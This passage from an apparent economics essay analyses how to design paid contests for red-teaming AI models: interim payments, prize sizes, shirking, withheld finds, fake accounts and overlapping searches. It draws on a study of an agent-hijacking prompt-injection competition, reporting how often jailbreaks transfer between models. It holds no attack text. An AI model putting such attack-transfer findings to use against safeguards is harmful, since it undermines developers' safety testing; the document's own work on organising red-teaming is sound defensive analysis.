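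A defence contractor might pay such a fee to compete for a large order, but few security researchers are likely to pay $10,800 to attack a company's chatbot, particularly when other companies let them try for free. Most would rather keep the money than take a one-in-five chance at $53,900, even if the two are worth the same on average. A red-teaming organiser will therefore probably have to leave participants most of the rent.

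Some of the rent may not be wasted, since an organiser who pays well can be more selective about whom she admits. But this benefit is outside the model, where all contestants are equally good.

### The earlier version with rising prizes

In Letina and Benkert's 2016 paper, the organiser raises the prize over time instead of making interim payments. This also leads to a global stopping rule and the first best. Letina and Benkert describe the design as combining the best features of races and fixed-prize tournaments.

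In the same simplified model, if the prize grows by *nC* in every period that the contest continues, waiting one more period costs the organiser *nC*. This is the same cost as with interim payments, so she stops at the same threshold.

Participants now pay for their own search and get nothing back unless they win. If the current prize is *P*, searching from now on is worth *P*/*n* − *C* to each of them, because the growth in the prize covers their later costs on average. Someone who skips a period saves *C* and, if no rival succeeds, can expect *P*/*n* from the larger prize afterwards. He prefers to search if:

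*P*/*n* − *C* ≥ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *P*/*n*

This rearranges to the same effort condition as before, applied to the opening prize. In the example, the organiser would start the prize at $53,900, add $10,000 a week, and pay about $88,100 in total on average. She saves $10,000 only because she pays nothing for the opening week.

For red-teaming, the rising prize has a large practical advantage because the organiser pays nothing to idle people, and so could let in thousands of strangers without paying each of them every week. The rising prize would also be easier to explain, and the American Economic Association names complexity as one of the drawbacks of interim payments.

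The disadvantage is that participants carry all the risk. In the example, four out of five would search for more than a month and earn nothing, as they would in an ordinary race. People who can't afford that will stay away, however good they are. Rising prizes also make it more tempting to withhold a finding, because the finder would collect the whole weekly increase of $10,000, whereas an interim payment would bring him $2,000.

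An organiser could combine the two by paying a small retainer to a vetted group and raising the prize each week by the rest of the search cost. As long as the retainer and the increase add up to *nC*, waiting costs her the right amount.

### The assumptions, and how red-teaming breaks them

The design's efficiency depends on a list of assumptions, most of which are more believable for a laboratory experiment than for a jailbreak contest.

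| Assumption | Why the design needs it | In red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Draws are independent | Each extra searcher adds a fresh chance of success | Broken: people try similar tricks |
| The organiser can judge a find at once | She has to know when a find passes the threshold | Often broken: impact can be hard to measure |
| Participants report finds immediately | She can't stop for a find she hasn't seen | Strained: waiting can pay |
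| Participants can't build on each other's work | Otherwise it may pay to let others search first | Broken when findings become public |
| Everyone knows the odds, and they stay the same | A fruitless month is then no reason to give up | Broken: there may be no flaw to find |
| Everyone has the same skill and costs | One payment and one prize then suit everybody | Broken: experts compete with beginners |
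| Only the best find matters | One good find can end the contest | Holds for a launch decision, broken if she wants many flaws |
| Old finds keep their value | She can hold one while looking for a better one | Broken if engineers change the system during the contest |
| The number of real participants is known | The interim payments have to match the true cost of search | Holds with vetting, broken by fake accounts |
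| Participants care only about average earnings | A small chance of a large prize is then as good as a wage | Partly broken: some need steady income, others enjoy the work |
| The organiser can charge for entry | This is how she recovers the rent | Broken in practice |
| The organiser keeps her promises | Participants have to believe that the prize will come | Usually holds, with a clear contract |

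If a flaw may not exist, the efficient rule is no longer a fixed threshold. Halac and colleagues show that the search should also end once repeated failure has made success too unlikely.

If engineers patch the system halfway through the contest, the organiser can partly solve the problem by retesting a red-teamer's best find and treating it as worthless if it no longer works. The threshold stays the same, but she may fall back below it and have to resume searching. Freezing the system for the length of the contest would be simpler, and a company could do this more easily before a launch than after one.

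Differences in skill are harder to deal with. Suppose one of the five participants is a beginner with a 1 per cent chance of success each week, while the others still have 5 per cent. He collects the same interim payments as they do if he shirks, but has less than a 5 per cent chance of winning the prize if he searches. In the model, the organiser would have to offer about $231,000 to make him prefer searching, which is more than the jailbreak is worth to her. She would do better to turn him away, or to let him compete for the prize without interim payments. Without those payments he would gain nothing by staying in the contest and not searching, but with so little chance of winning he might not search anyway.

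## Setting the payment, the prize and the number of participants

Suppose a company invites ten security researchers to look for one decisive jailbreak before a launch. A week of searching costs each researcher $1,000 in time and gives them a 5 per cent chance of a qualifying find. A real organiser would have to guess both figures.

She sets the interim payment equal to the cost of search, so each participant receives $1,000 a week. The effort condition then gives the smallest final prize that keeps all ten searching:

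*P* ≥ $10,000 / (1 − 0.95⁹) ≈ $27,000

Each week there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten participants succeeds, so the contest lasts about 2.5 weeks on average. She spends about $25,000 on interim payments and about $52,000 in total, including the prize.

### How many people to invite

| Participants | Smallest prize | Average length | Interim payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
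| 2 | $40,000 | 10.3 weeks | $20,500 | $60,500 |
| 5 | $27,000 | 4.4 weeks | $22,100 | $49,100 |
| 10 | $27,000 | 2.5 weeks | $24,900 | $52,000 |
| 20 | $32,100 | 1.6 weeks | $31,200 | $63,300 |

With two participants, a shirker has one rival, who takes 20 weeks on average to end the contest. Shirking is therefore worth $20,000, and since each participant has an even chance of winning, the prize must be at least $40,000. With 20 participants, the 19 rivals end the contest much sooner, so shirking is worth only $1,600. But each participant now has a one-in-twenty chance of winning, so the prize must be at least 20 times that amount, or about $32,000. The minimum prize is lowest with seven participants, at about $26,400.

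Ten participants cost $2,900 more than five and finish nearly two weeks sooner. A group of ten also copes better with shirking. With five participants at the minimum prize, one shirker is enough to make the others stop searching too. If one of ten shirks, the prize needed to keep the other nine searching falls slightly. Up to half of the ten could shirk and the rest would still want to search, although the organiser would be paying the shirkers too.

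If she invites 20 people and still offers $27,000, about ten will search, and the other ten will collect a total of $10,000 a week without searching.

In contests without interim payments, adding people can reduce the chance of a find. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a search in which each person knows their own cost and takes part only if their chance of the prize is worth it. Suppose a search costs each person just under $3,750 and succeeds half the time, and the prize is $10,000. If the organiser invites two people, both search, and the chance of a find is 75 per cent. If she invites thousands, searching pays only if nearly everyone else stays out. On average about 1.2 people search, there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody does, and the chance of a find drops to about 45 per cent.

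*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) makes a similar case for limiting the number of hunters in private bug bounties, because each extra hunter lowers the others' chance of winning and therefore reduces their effort.

### What a race would cost

If the organiser could write down a standard that anyone can check, she could run a race with a prize of about $24,900 and no interim payments. The same ten people would search just as hard, because a one-in-ten chance at that prize is worth enough to cover the 2.5 weeks of work each expects to do. Halac and colleagues find that, among contests that announce each success immediately, people search the most when the first success wins the whole prize.

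The interim-payment contest costs $27,000 more. All of that is rent, about $2,700 for each participant.

An entry fee of $2,700 would recover the rent and reduce her net cost to that of the race. But nine of the ten participants would lose their fee, and even much smaller charges are contentious in this field. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen proposes about $100 per report to deter junk reports generated by AI tools, and expects the idea to make people very upset. He concedes that scammers could set up fake bounties to pocket the money. He would like to refund anyone who reports in good faith, but thinks disputes over who did so might force a programme to charge a non-refundable fee instead.

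A refundable deposit has a further problem when the organiser can't see effort. *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a worker whose cost of a day's work varies between $0 and $10. The firm takes a $100 deposit and returns it if he works. It can then pay him the average cost of $5, and he'll turn up even on days when his cost is higher. This works because the firm can see whether he worked. A red-teaming organiser who can't see this would end up either refunding people who didn't try or penalising honest people who found nothing.

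She could instead lower the interim payment. At $500 a week, the smallest prize is about $26,000 and the total cost falls to $38,400, but she would stop the search too late. Suppose the best possible jailbreak is worth $200,000 to her and somebody has reported one worth $180,000. Another week of search has a 40 per cent chance of gaining her $20,000, an expected gain of $8,000. The participants' time for that week is worth $10,000, more than the expected gain, so the search should stop. But she pays them only $5,000 for the week, so she continues. People who expect this will want a larger prize or stay away.

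This matters less if a jailbreak either delays the launch or is useless, because the organiser then gains nothing by waiting once she has a good one. Paying each participant $100 a week would be enough to make her stop. The smallest prize would be about $25,100 and the total about $27,600, only $2,700 more than the race. Participants would carry nearly all the risk, as they do in a race. And if the company wanted to stall for another reason, such as to avoid missing a launch date, weekly payments totalling $1,000 would hardly deter it.

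### When full interim payments are worth their price

The extra $27,000 protects against rewarding the wrong find. Suppose a qualifying find is worth $200,000, and a find that merely satisfies a badly written standard is worth nothing. If the organiser has time for only one contest, the interim payments are worth the extra money when a race would have more than about a 14 per cent chance of rewarding the wrong find.

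If she has time to hold another race, the case is much weaker. She would pay $24,900 each time, so repeating the race until she got a real find would be cheaper on average unless more than half of the races failed. She would presumably also write better rules the second time.

Full payments therefore suit a fairly narrow case, in which the organiser can recognise a good find but can't define one in advance, some finds are much better than others, and the first attempt has to succeed. A company testing a new kind of safeguard shortly before launch might be in that position. A company that has run the same bounty for several models has probably learned enough to write a standard for good finds.

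### Why paying more backfires

An organiser who worries about effort may be tempted to raise the interim payment, which makes effort harder to get. A searching participant expects the contest to last 2.49 weeks. A shirker expects it to last 2.70 weeks, because his own search can't end it. An extra dollar a week is therefore worth about 21 cents more to the shirker. Each participant expects only a tenth of the prize, so the prize has to rise by ten times that difference, or $2.12. If *m* is the weekly payment to each participant, the smallest prize is:

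*P* ≥ $24,900 + 2.12 × *m*

If she doubles the payment to $2,000, the prize has to rise to about $29,200 and the total cost rises to $79,000, but the participants search no harder than before.

She would also stop too soon, because each week would cost her twice what it costs the participants.

*When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect in contests where skill and effort determine the ranking. A prize for last place lowers everyone's performance because it narrows the gap in reward between winning and losing.

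### When a participant would sit on a find

The American Economic Association notes that participants can be tempted to withhold a find. This temptation depends on their rivals as well as on the size of the interim payments.

Suppose a participant has a qualifying find and could claim the prize today. If he waits a week, he collects another payment without having to search, but he loses the prize if any of his rivals makes a qualifying find first. He gains by waiting if:

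*m* > (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹) × *P*

With nine active rivals, a finder who delays reporting has a 37 per cent chance of being beaten to the prize. Waiting would put about $10,000 of expected prize money at risk to gain $1,000, so he reports. With a $27,000 prize, the weekly payment would have to be about ten times the cost of search before withholding became profitable. A prize large enough to make people search is therefore more than enough to deter withholding, because a finder who withholds risks the whole prize, while a shirker gives up only a tenth of it.

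That protection works only if he worries that someone else will match his find. If he thinks the chance of that happening within the week is below 3.7 per cent, he does better to wait. An expert who has spent weeks on an unusual method might well put the chance that low. In the rising-prize version, where the prize grows by $10,000 a week, the threshold is 27 per cent. So an organiser who expects one or two people to be far ahead of the field should probably prefer interim payments.

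*Strategic Delay in R&D Projects* (Schulte and Verbeck, 2021) analyses the same temptation in a contract with one researcher and two periods. The researcher can hide an early success but can't fake one. He reports it straight away only if the reward for early success is at least the discounted reward for late success. When the organiser mainly wants a result eventually, the rewards that would draw the right effort break this condition. She then has to accept too much effort in the first period and too little in the second, or delay the start of the project so that there is no early success to hide. Adding a second researcher makes this conflict between effort and prompt reporting less common, whether or not the organiser fines a researcher who reports failure when the other has succeeded.

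Schulte and Verbeck also suggest random checks on whether participants who reported failure had succeeded. A company that hosts the model could do this quite cheaply, because its logs show when a jailbreak first worked. It could refuse the prize to anyone who had held the winning attack for more than a few days. A careful participant could evade this check by developing his attack on a different model and trying it on the target only when he wanted the prize. Schulte and Verbeck also note that a hidden success may be hard to prove in court.

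Someone with a very good find might skip the contest and try to bargain with the company. Ding and Wolfstetter (2009), in *Prizes and Lemons*, note that theories of research contests usually assume people submit whatever they have. They study a buyer who can't commit to refusing offers made outside the contest. If a jailbreak is worth $200,000 to the company, its finder may think $27,000 is too little. The contest agreement can forbid private deals, but the company has to be willing to enforce it when someone offers to sell it a serious flaw.

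### People who sign up for the payments

The worked example has ten honest participants, but an organiser who advertises $1,000 a week will attract others. If 90 more people join with no intention of searching, the weekly bill rises from $10,000 to $100,000. Another week of search by the ten honest people is worth only about $80,000 to her, even if a qualifying find is worth $200,000. Her best stopping rule would then be to pay the prize and end the search on the first day, before anyone has found the flaw.

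Vetting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic picked for its first large jailbreak bounty were active. At that rate, an organiser would have to admit about 22 people to get ten searchers, which would add about $30,000 to her interim payments. The payments might also attract a worse mix of people than Anthropic's bounty did. If screening 40 applicants at $200 each prevented most of the extra payments, the $8,000 would be well spent.

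Ordinary bounty programmes don't have to decide how many participants to admit, because they spend little on unsuccessful ones beyond the time it takes to read their reports. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, from the security company Sophos, reports that about 420 researchers took part in its programme in 2025 and that it paid $59,400 for just over 50 reports, so at most about one participant in eight earned anything. Paying all 420 of them $1,000 for one week would have cost about seven times the year's rewards.

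One person with several accounts is a worse problem than one idle person. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which people share a reward of 10 according to how many identities they hold, and each identity costs 0.1. If others hold three identities in total, a person with one nets 2.4 and a person with two nets 3.8. The second identity takes money from other people in that example, but in an interim-payment contest the organiser pays extra for it, about $2,700 on average if everyone else searches.

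Owning a second account also weakens a participant's reason to search, since a successful search would end the payments to both accounts. At the minimum prize, someone with two of the ten accounts would expect about $5,700 from searching through one of them and about $5,900 from leaving both idle, so he would stop searching. An entry fee of $2,700 per account would take back most of this money, but two idle accounts would still bring in about $500 more than their fees. A fee of $3,000 would make them unprofitable, but honest participants would then expect to lose about $300 each by joining. The organiser therefore has to check identities, which may put off good jailbreakers who work under pseudonyms.

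Holding back the interim payments until the end would help if she can detect at least some idleness. Liu shows that postponed pay works like a deposit when a firm can't charge its workers, because anyone who quits forfeits it. She would still owe $10,000 for every extra week, so she would have the same reason to stop. If the forfeited money returned to her, delay would cost her less. One reader of Cohen's post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would work here too. But participants who need a steady income would lose one of the scheme's main attractions.

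### Participants who use AI agents

AI tools let people produce far more entries for the same effort. Liu and colleagues report that competition on the contest platforms Kaggle and Freelancer rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, fabricated and inaccurate reports have led some companies to suspend their bounty schemes. GitHub takes a more mixed view in *Raising the bar*, saying that AI and other new tools have made security research easier to enter, which gives the company more chances to find real flaws.

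AI agents make it hard for the organiser of an interim-payment contest to know what search costs. Suppose they let each participant do a week's search for $200, with the same 5 per cent chance of success. The right interim payment is now $200 and the smallest prize about $5,400, for a total of about $10,400. An organiser who still pays $1,000 a week and a $27,000 prize spends $52,000 on the same search. She also stops too early, because each week costs her five times what it costs the participants.

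Activity logs also become less useful, because one person could have an agent send thousands of plausible queries from several accounts overnight without putting much thought into any of them.

It is sensible for the organiser to run the obvious tools herself first and pay outsiders for what those tools miss. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) takes this approach for Firefox, favouring novel research over work that repeats open-source tools or the company's internal results. This uses some of the organiser's computing time and leaves participants with harder targets, so the weekly chance of success will be lower and the prize may have to rise.

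### Choosing among unequal applicants

Vetting can also keep out beginners, who would search only if the prize were very large. By contrast, an expert whose time costs $2,000 a week but who has a 15 per cent chance of success would search if the prize were above about $18,700, even though the interim payment covers only half of his costs. The organiser can therefore pay everyone the same and still attract people whose time is expensive, as long as they are skilled enough. If the expert replaces one of the ten, the other nine need a prize of about $27,900, only slightly more than before.

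*Markets for ideas* suggests another way to handle unequal entrants. In its simulations of contests for advertising ideas, the platform could get better results by offering more prizes while limiting how many each participant can win. This suits an organiser who wants to find many different flaws better than one who wants a single decisive break.

Liu and colleagues recommend a much shorter shortlist than the one in the worked example. In their model, the organiser ranks applicants by ability, admits the best few and announces the score of the strongest applicant she rejected. Admitting exactly two people produces the best single performance, a third better than with no shortlist. The length of the shortlist does not affect the total performance of everyone admitted.

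Jailbreaking contests shouldn't copy that model's figure of two participants, because in the model more effort reliably improves performance. Finding a jailbreak depends heavily on luck, and in the worked example two people would take ten weeks on average and need a $40,000 prize. The model also assumes that the organiser can measure ability beforehand, although its results held up in reported simulations with some error. Past results or an unpaid qualifying round would give the organiser a rough measure. Both favour people who are good at familiar kinds of attack, so they may exclude newcomers with odd ideas, whom crowdsourcing is supposed to reach.

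Participants who show ability at the start may not keep up their effort. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) studies bounties in which the organiser plants flaws alongside the real ones. She could use a planted flaw to check who is searching. If an honest participant has an 80 per cent chance of finding it in a week, he would miss it two weeks running only 4 per cent of the time. She could ask anyone who missed it twice to explain what he had been trying. The check catches only people who do nothing at all, since a flaw that easy to find needs little more than a shallow search. Participants who talk to each other could also get around the check by sharing the flaw.

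## When participants find the same things

The worked example treated each researcher's week as a separate 5 per cent chance of a find. In practice, red-teamers often search in the same places because they run the same tools, read the same public write-ups and practise on related models that share weaknesses. A system may also have one weakness that any competent person can find within days. As a result, researchers tend to succeed or fail together.

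In 2026, the developers of the Linux operating system were receiving duplicate bug reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and separately reporting the same bugs. By March, the private security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most described real bugs, so rejecting inaccurate reports would not have solved the problem. In TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*, Torvalds, who leads the project, complains of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". The report counts include both duplicates and new bugs, so they don't give a duplicate rate.

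Secrecy made the duplication worse, because reporters couldn't see what others had already sent. The Linux project now treats bugs found with AI tools as public and asks people to send them straight to the responsible maintainer. OpenAI's bio bounty also keeps reports secret under NDAs, but publishing a jailbreak for weapons questions would be dangerous. An organiser there could tell participants which kinds of attack she has already received without explaining how they work.

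### What overlap does to the prize

Suppose all ten participants in the worked example would succeed in the same week or not at all. The weekly chance of any find is then 5 per cent instead of 40. The chance that rivals end the contest while a participant skips a week is also 5 per cent, so the effort condition becomes:

0.05 × *P*/10 ≥ $1,000, so *P* ≥ $200,000

The contest lasts 20 weeks on average, so the interim payments come to another $200,000. The organiser spends $400,000 on a search that one person could have done just as quickly with $20,000 worth of work. Each extra participant adds $20,000 to the prize and $20,000 to the interim payments but doesn't speed up the find.

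An organiser who wrongly assumed that participants' findings were independent and offered $27,000 would get no search. Even if only two people searched, each would expect $13,500 from the prize but would need $20,000. Someone searching alone would have no rival, and so no reason to hurry. The organiser would pay out $10,000 a week while everybody waited.

With two participants, the smallest prize is $40,000 whether or not their finds are correlated, because each has only one rival. Perfect correlation raises the total cost from $60,500 to $80,000, which is still much less than $400,000. If she suspects that everyone will search the same way, she should invite very few people.

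Real overlap is presumably somewhere in between. In the table below, a correlation of 0.5 means that all ten succeed or fail together in half of the weeks and independently in the other half, and nobody knows in advance which kind of week it will be.

| Correlation | Weekly chance of any find | Smallest prize | Average length | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $27,000 | 2.5 weeks | $52,000 |
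| 0.25 | 31% | $34,500 | 3.2 weeks | $66,400 |
| 0.5 | 23% | $47,600 | 4.4 weeks | $92,000 |
| 0.75 | 14% | $77,000 | 7.3 weeks | $149,500 |
| 1 | 5% | $200,000 | 20 weeks | $400,000 |

Mild overlap adds an affordable amount to the prize, and the largest increases are near the bottom of the table. An organiser who can't measure the correlation could reasonably offer $50,000 instead of $27,000, which would be enough for correlations up to about 0.5.

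Overlap also makes her give up too early. Say she already has a jailbreak worth $100,000, and the best possible one is worth $200,000. If finds are perfectly correlated, another week gives her a 5 per cent chance of gaining $100,000, an expected gain of $5,000. That would justify one person's $1,000 of work, but she has to pay ten people a total of $10,000, so she stops.

Overlap is even worse for an organiser who wants evidence that her system is safe. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a flaw exists, and ten people search for six weeks without finding it. The probability falls to about 4 per cent if they searched independently, but only to 42 per cent if their searches were perfectly correlated, the same as if one person had searched for six weeks.

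### How much searches overlap in practice

The Gray Swan hijacking competition gives some evidence on how often people converge. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* groups successful attacks with nearly identical wording and keeps the five groups that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of these groups, with 98 attacks in total, each came from a single participant. The fifth had 19 attacks from nine participants.

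So most of the near-copying they detected was people reusing their own tricks. This is a problem for anyone who pays by the number of finds, but it doesn't make different participants' finds correlated. However, the method would miss cases where two people had the same idea but worded it differently, and the researchers think shared knowledge of familiar techniques may have led people to similar attacks. Earlier research had widely discussed two of the three most successful strategies.

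The researchers also measured how often attacks carry over between models by rerunning 2,679 successful ones against the 13 models in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI likewise stresses that attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones but not the other way round.

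These rates measure how much the models' weaknesses overlap, not how often two people find the same thing. They may be too high, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. But they suggest that an organiser with several models to test could have people attack the strongest one and then rerun their attacks on the others herself, which would be cheaper than paying separately for each model. She would need to run each attack several times, because many failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally broken.

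Some old attacks also work on new versions of a model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, yet 16 per cent of the attacks worked on it, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before opening a contest on a new model, a company should therefore test it against the attacks that worked on the previous one.

### Why a fixed prize draws people together

Letina and Schmutzler's *Inducing Variety* shows that a fixed prize can lead participants to cluster, though one might expect them to spread out on their own to avoid competition.

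In their model, two participants each choose an approach, represented by a point on a line from 0 to 1. One point is the best approach, but nobody knows which. Everyone has the same beliefs about where it is, centred on the middle of the line. The closer a participant's approach is to the best one, the better the result, and all approaches cost the same. If the prize is fixed, both participants choose the middle, because each cares only about beating the other and the one nearer the middle wins more often.

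Suppose the best approach is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and a find loses value in proportion to its distance from that approach, up to $100,000 over the full length. If both participants choose the middle, each find is worth $25,000 less than the ideal on average. If they choose the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along, the better find falls short by an average of $12,500.

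Letina and Schmutzler use a bonus tournament to get participants to spread out. The organiser allows two prices, one low and one high. After everyone has seen both results, each participant asks for one of the prices, and the organiser buys whichever result is the better deal. A participant can therefore get the high price only if his result is better than his rival's by at least the difference between the prices.

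In the example, the low price could be zero and the high price $50,000. The participant at the quarter point gets the high price when the best approach lies to his left, which happens a quarter of the time. If he moved towards the middle, his lead would never reach $50,000. If he moved further out, it would reach $50,000 less often, so he stays where he is.

This depends on several conditions that red-teaming might not meet. Participants have to see how good each other's results are before naming a price. They can't shirk in the basic model, but when Letina and Schmutzler allow shirking, no contest produces any variety once research is expensive enough. Unusual approaches also must not cost much more than obvious ones, which is doubtful when anyone can download a standard attack tool. With more than three participants, and every approach equally likely to be the best, a fixed prize produces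 some variety, but too little. Adding a second prize increases duplication.

The final prize in Benkert and Letina's contest is fixed, so it probably gives participants the same reason to crowd together. If the organiser added a bonus, they could avoid paying it by keeping the contest open until a rival caught up with the leader.

According to a footnote in *Inducing Variety*, the two participants choose the same approach partly because they agree on what is promising. If they disagreed, even a fixed prize would produce some variety. A simpler way to get variety, then, is to choose participants with different backgrounds and tools. An organiser choosing ten people from forty applicants could do this even if some of those chosen have slightly weaker records.

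### Rewarding separate approaches

*Innovation Contests with Distinct Approaches* (Block, 2023) models correlation more directly. Each approach either works or doesn't, and nobody knows which in advance. Each person following an approach that works has some chance of success, while everyone following one that doesn't work fails. The organiser needs only one success.

Suppose two participants compete for a $20,000 prize, which they split equally if both succeed. Method A works half the time, and when it does, it works for everyone who tries it. Method B works 30 per cent of the time, independently of A. If one participant is already using A, the other expects $5,000 from using A too and $4,500 from trying B, so both use A. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then 50 per cent, but it would be 65 per cent if one used A and the other used B.

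The person who joins A collects half of a prize that his rival would have won anyway. He is paid for the average success of everyone using A, but the organiser cares only about what he adds. If *a* and *b* are the chances that one person succeeds with each method, and the two cost the same, the second participant should join A only when the correlation between successes on A is below:

(*a* − *b*)/*a*

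Here that is 0.4. With this prize he would join A whatever the correlation was.

To find the best allocation, Block assigns people one at a time, each to the method where they add the most. Suppose method A has a 60 per cent chance of being workable, method B has a 50 per cent chance, and anyone using a workable method succeeds half the time. The first person should use A, with a 30 per cent chance of success. If he fails, A looks less likely to be workable, so a second person using it would have only a 21 per cent chance. B offers 25 per cent, so the second person should use B. By the same reasoning, the third should use A and the fourth B. This procedure always finds the best allocation when every method costs the same. It can fail when costs differ, because two cheap attempts may be better than the expensive one that looked best at first.

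A larger prize can reduce the chance of a find. In another of Block's examples, two people can choose between a fast method that works half the time and a slow one that works two thirds of the time. Either method costs, say, $1,000 up front, and the first success wins. With a prize of $1,750, only the slow method is worth trying, and one person tries it. At $2,250, the fast method becomes worthwhile too, and whoever uses it makes the slow one unprofitable. The chance of a find therefore falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

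The same could happen in red-teaming if people who quickly try familiar tricks drive out those who would spend weeks on something new. Interim payments would cover a slower participant's costs, but that participant could still lose the prize to someone faster.

Block's remedy is a separate reward for each approach, which only the people who succeed with that approach share. The organiser decides how many people she wants on each one and sets the reward slightly above:

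number of people × cost of search / chance that at least one of them succeeds

If ten people follow one approach and their results are perfectly correlated, the formula gives a prize of $200,000, the same as the smallest prize in the interim-payment contest. If she can identify ten independent approaches and wants one person on each, it gives a prize of $20,000 per approach. On average she pays out $10,000 a week, which is what the search costs. If two people chose the same approach and always succeeded together, each would expect $500 for $1,000 of work, so one of them would leave. If nobody chose an approach, someone could make a small profit by taking it up.

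The drawback is that she pays for a success on every approach even though she needed only one. Block therefore adds an efficient-stopping condition, under which successes after the period of the first one earn no reward. This saves money and lets people stop searching, but it can disrupt the allocation.

Block's counterexample has three people and two approaches. In dollar terms, the fast approach costs $1,000 and succeeds 75 per cent of the time in the first period. The slow approach costs $1,500 in the first period and $500 in the second, and succeeds half the time, but only in the second period. Everyone who takes the same approach succeeds or fails together. The organiser wants one person on each approach and the third to stay out.

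The person on the slow approach gets paid only one time in eight, so his reward has to be $13,000. But then the person on the fast approach would rather switch to the slow one and share that reward, because once he leaves, nobody can end the contest early. The organiser could keep him on the fast approach by raising its reward to $3,000, but that would also attract the third person, so no pair of rewards works.

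Block proves that the condition works when a find is valuable enough and there are enough participants, because anyone joining a crowded slow approach gets only a small share of its reward. But in his model there are only two periods, everyone can see what everyone else is doing, and nobody can change approach. Red-teamers can change methods in an afternoon, and they could also describe an ordinary attack in whatever terms earn the larger reward.

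### Paying the first reporter or everyone who finds it

The simplest rule for duplicates is to pay only the first person to report a flaw. The organiser has to judge whether two reports describe the same flaw, then check which was submitted first. The rule encourages participants to report quickly, especially when they are likely to find the same flaws. A participant who found a jailbreak with a popular tool knows that others may soon find it too, so he has little reason to withhold it. But he may rush his report, and the rule makes slow, original work riskier.

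Participants also have to trust that the earlier report exists. A company running an ordinary bounty saves money whenever it calls a report a duplicate, but the fixed final prize in an interim-payment contest removes that incentive. Either way, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of each report when it arrives, to prove later what it received and when.

Splitting the prize among everyone who made the same find in the same period gives participants about the same reason to search as giving it all to one of them at random, because the average payment is equal. Giving every finder a fixed fraction of the prize gives participants much less reason to search. Gersbach and colleagues compare ways of dividing a budget among randomly ranked finders. They find that one prize for the top rank draws the most searchers and equal prizes for every rank draw the fewest.

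In the worked example, if finds are independent and the contest lasts one week, a searcher expects about $1,080 from a $27,000 prize that goes to one of the finders. He expects only $135 if every finder gets $2,700 instead, because the organiser keeps the shares that nobody claims.

The prize can also be shared equally among everyone who succeeds, however late, as in one design in *Optimal Feedback in Contests*. Participants in that design learn about their rivals' successes only at intervals, so that the news doesn't discourage them. This keeps people working after the first find, which is wasteful if the organiser wants one decisive break but makes more sense if she wants to know how many people could find the flaw.

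Any rule that pays duplicates also makes a second account more valuable. If two finders split $27,000 equally, one of them could raise his take from $13,500 to $18,000 by submitting again through a friend and collecting two of three equal shares. The organiser then has to judge whether two people worked independently, which is much harder than judging whether they found the same thing.

Even unpaid duplicates are useful. An independent duplicate is good evidence that the participant who submitted it was searching, and attackers will probably also find a flaw that five people found in a week. Duplicates also help estimate how many flaws remain. If two people working independently each find ten flaws and five are the same, there are probably about 20 in total (10 × 10 / 5). But if they used the same tool and eight of their flaws match, the same calculation gives about 12. The true number could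 be far higher, because sharing a tool makes their findings overlap more, which makes the system look more thoroughly tested than it is.

### Paying for novelty or assigning areas

People still crowd onto the most promising approach when the prize is split or only the first reporter is paid. A bonus for new techniques prevents this if it makes up for their lower chance of success. In the two-method example, an extra $3,000 for a find made with method B would raise B's expected value from $4,500 to $5,400, enough to draw the second participant away from A.

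It is hard to decide which attacks count as new. The hijacking researchers had an AI model label the strategies in every submission, which produced more than 150,000 labels. Software sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which the researchers reduced to 27 strategies. An attack that falls in a new cluster may still use one of the 27 strategies that someone has already found. The researchers also matched each attempt to four strategies on average, so most attacks were combinations. They kept long runs of attempts by one person using one strategy because they weren't sure how to remove such duplicates.

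An organiser who pays for novelty should therefore publish her categories before the contest and say how she will treat combinations. Otherwise she will end up arguing with participants about whether an attack is new. Overly narrow categories will reward trivial variations, while very broad ones will leave people nothing new to find after the first week. She should also pay only for attacks that do serious harm, or participants will send her odd but useless ones.

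Giving each participant a separate area to search prevents duplication more directly. If the organiser could divide the search into ten equally promising areas with unrelated flaws, the worked example would return to a 40 per cent weekly chance of a find and a $27,000 prize. She wouldn't have to judge novelty, but she would need to know which areas are promising before anyone has searched them. She would also have to check that participants stay in their own areas, which is easy if the areas are targets on her own platform and much harder if they are techniques.

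Dividing people by model probably wouldn't separate them well, since attacks on one model so often work on others. The hijacking results suggest dividing them by type of task. Only one strategy was among the three most successful for more than one type of agent, where the types were agents that use software tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen. By contrast, one strategy was among the top three for OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Participants spread their effort unevenly, so these rankings are only a rough guide.

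Unequal areas cause the same problem as unequal skill. If one of the ten participants gets a hard area, where his weekly chance of a find is 1 per cent instead of 5, he will search only if the prize is at least about $127,000. Rotating the areas wouldn't solve this, because whoever had the hard area each week wouldn't search. The organiser could offer a larger prize for finds in hard areas, but then she would have a reason to wait for a find in an easy area, where the prize is smaller. She could remove that reason by committing to pay out the same total however the contest ends, with whatever the winner doesn't receive going to charity.

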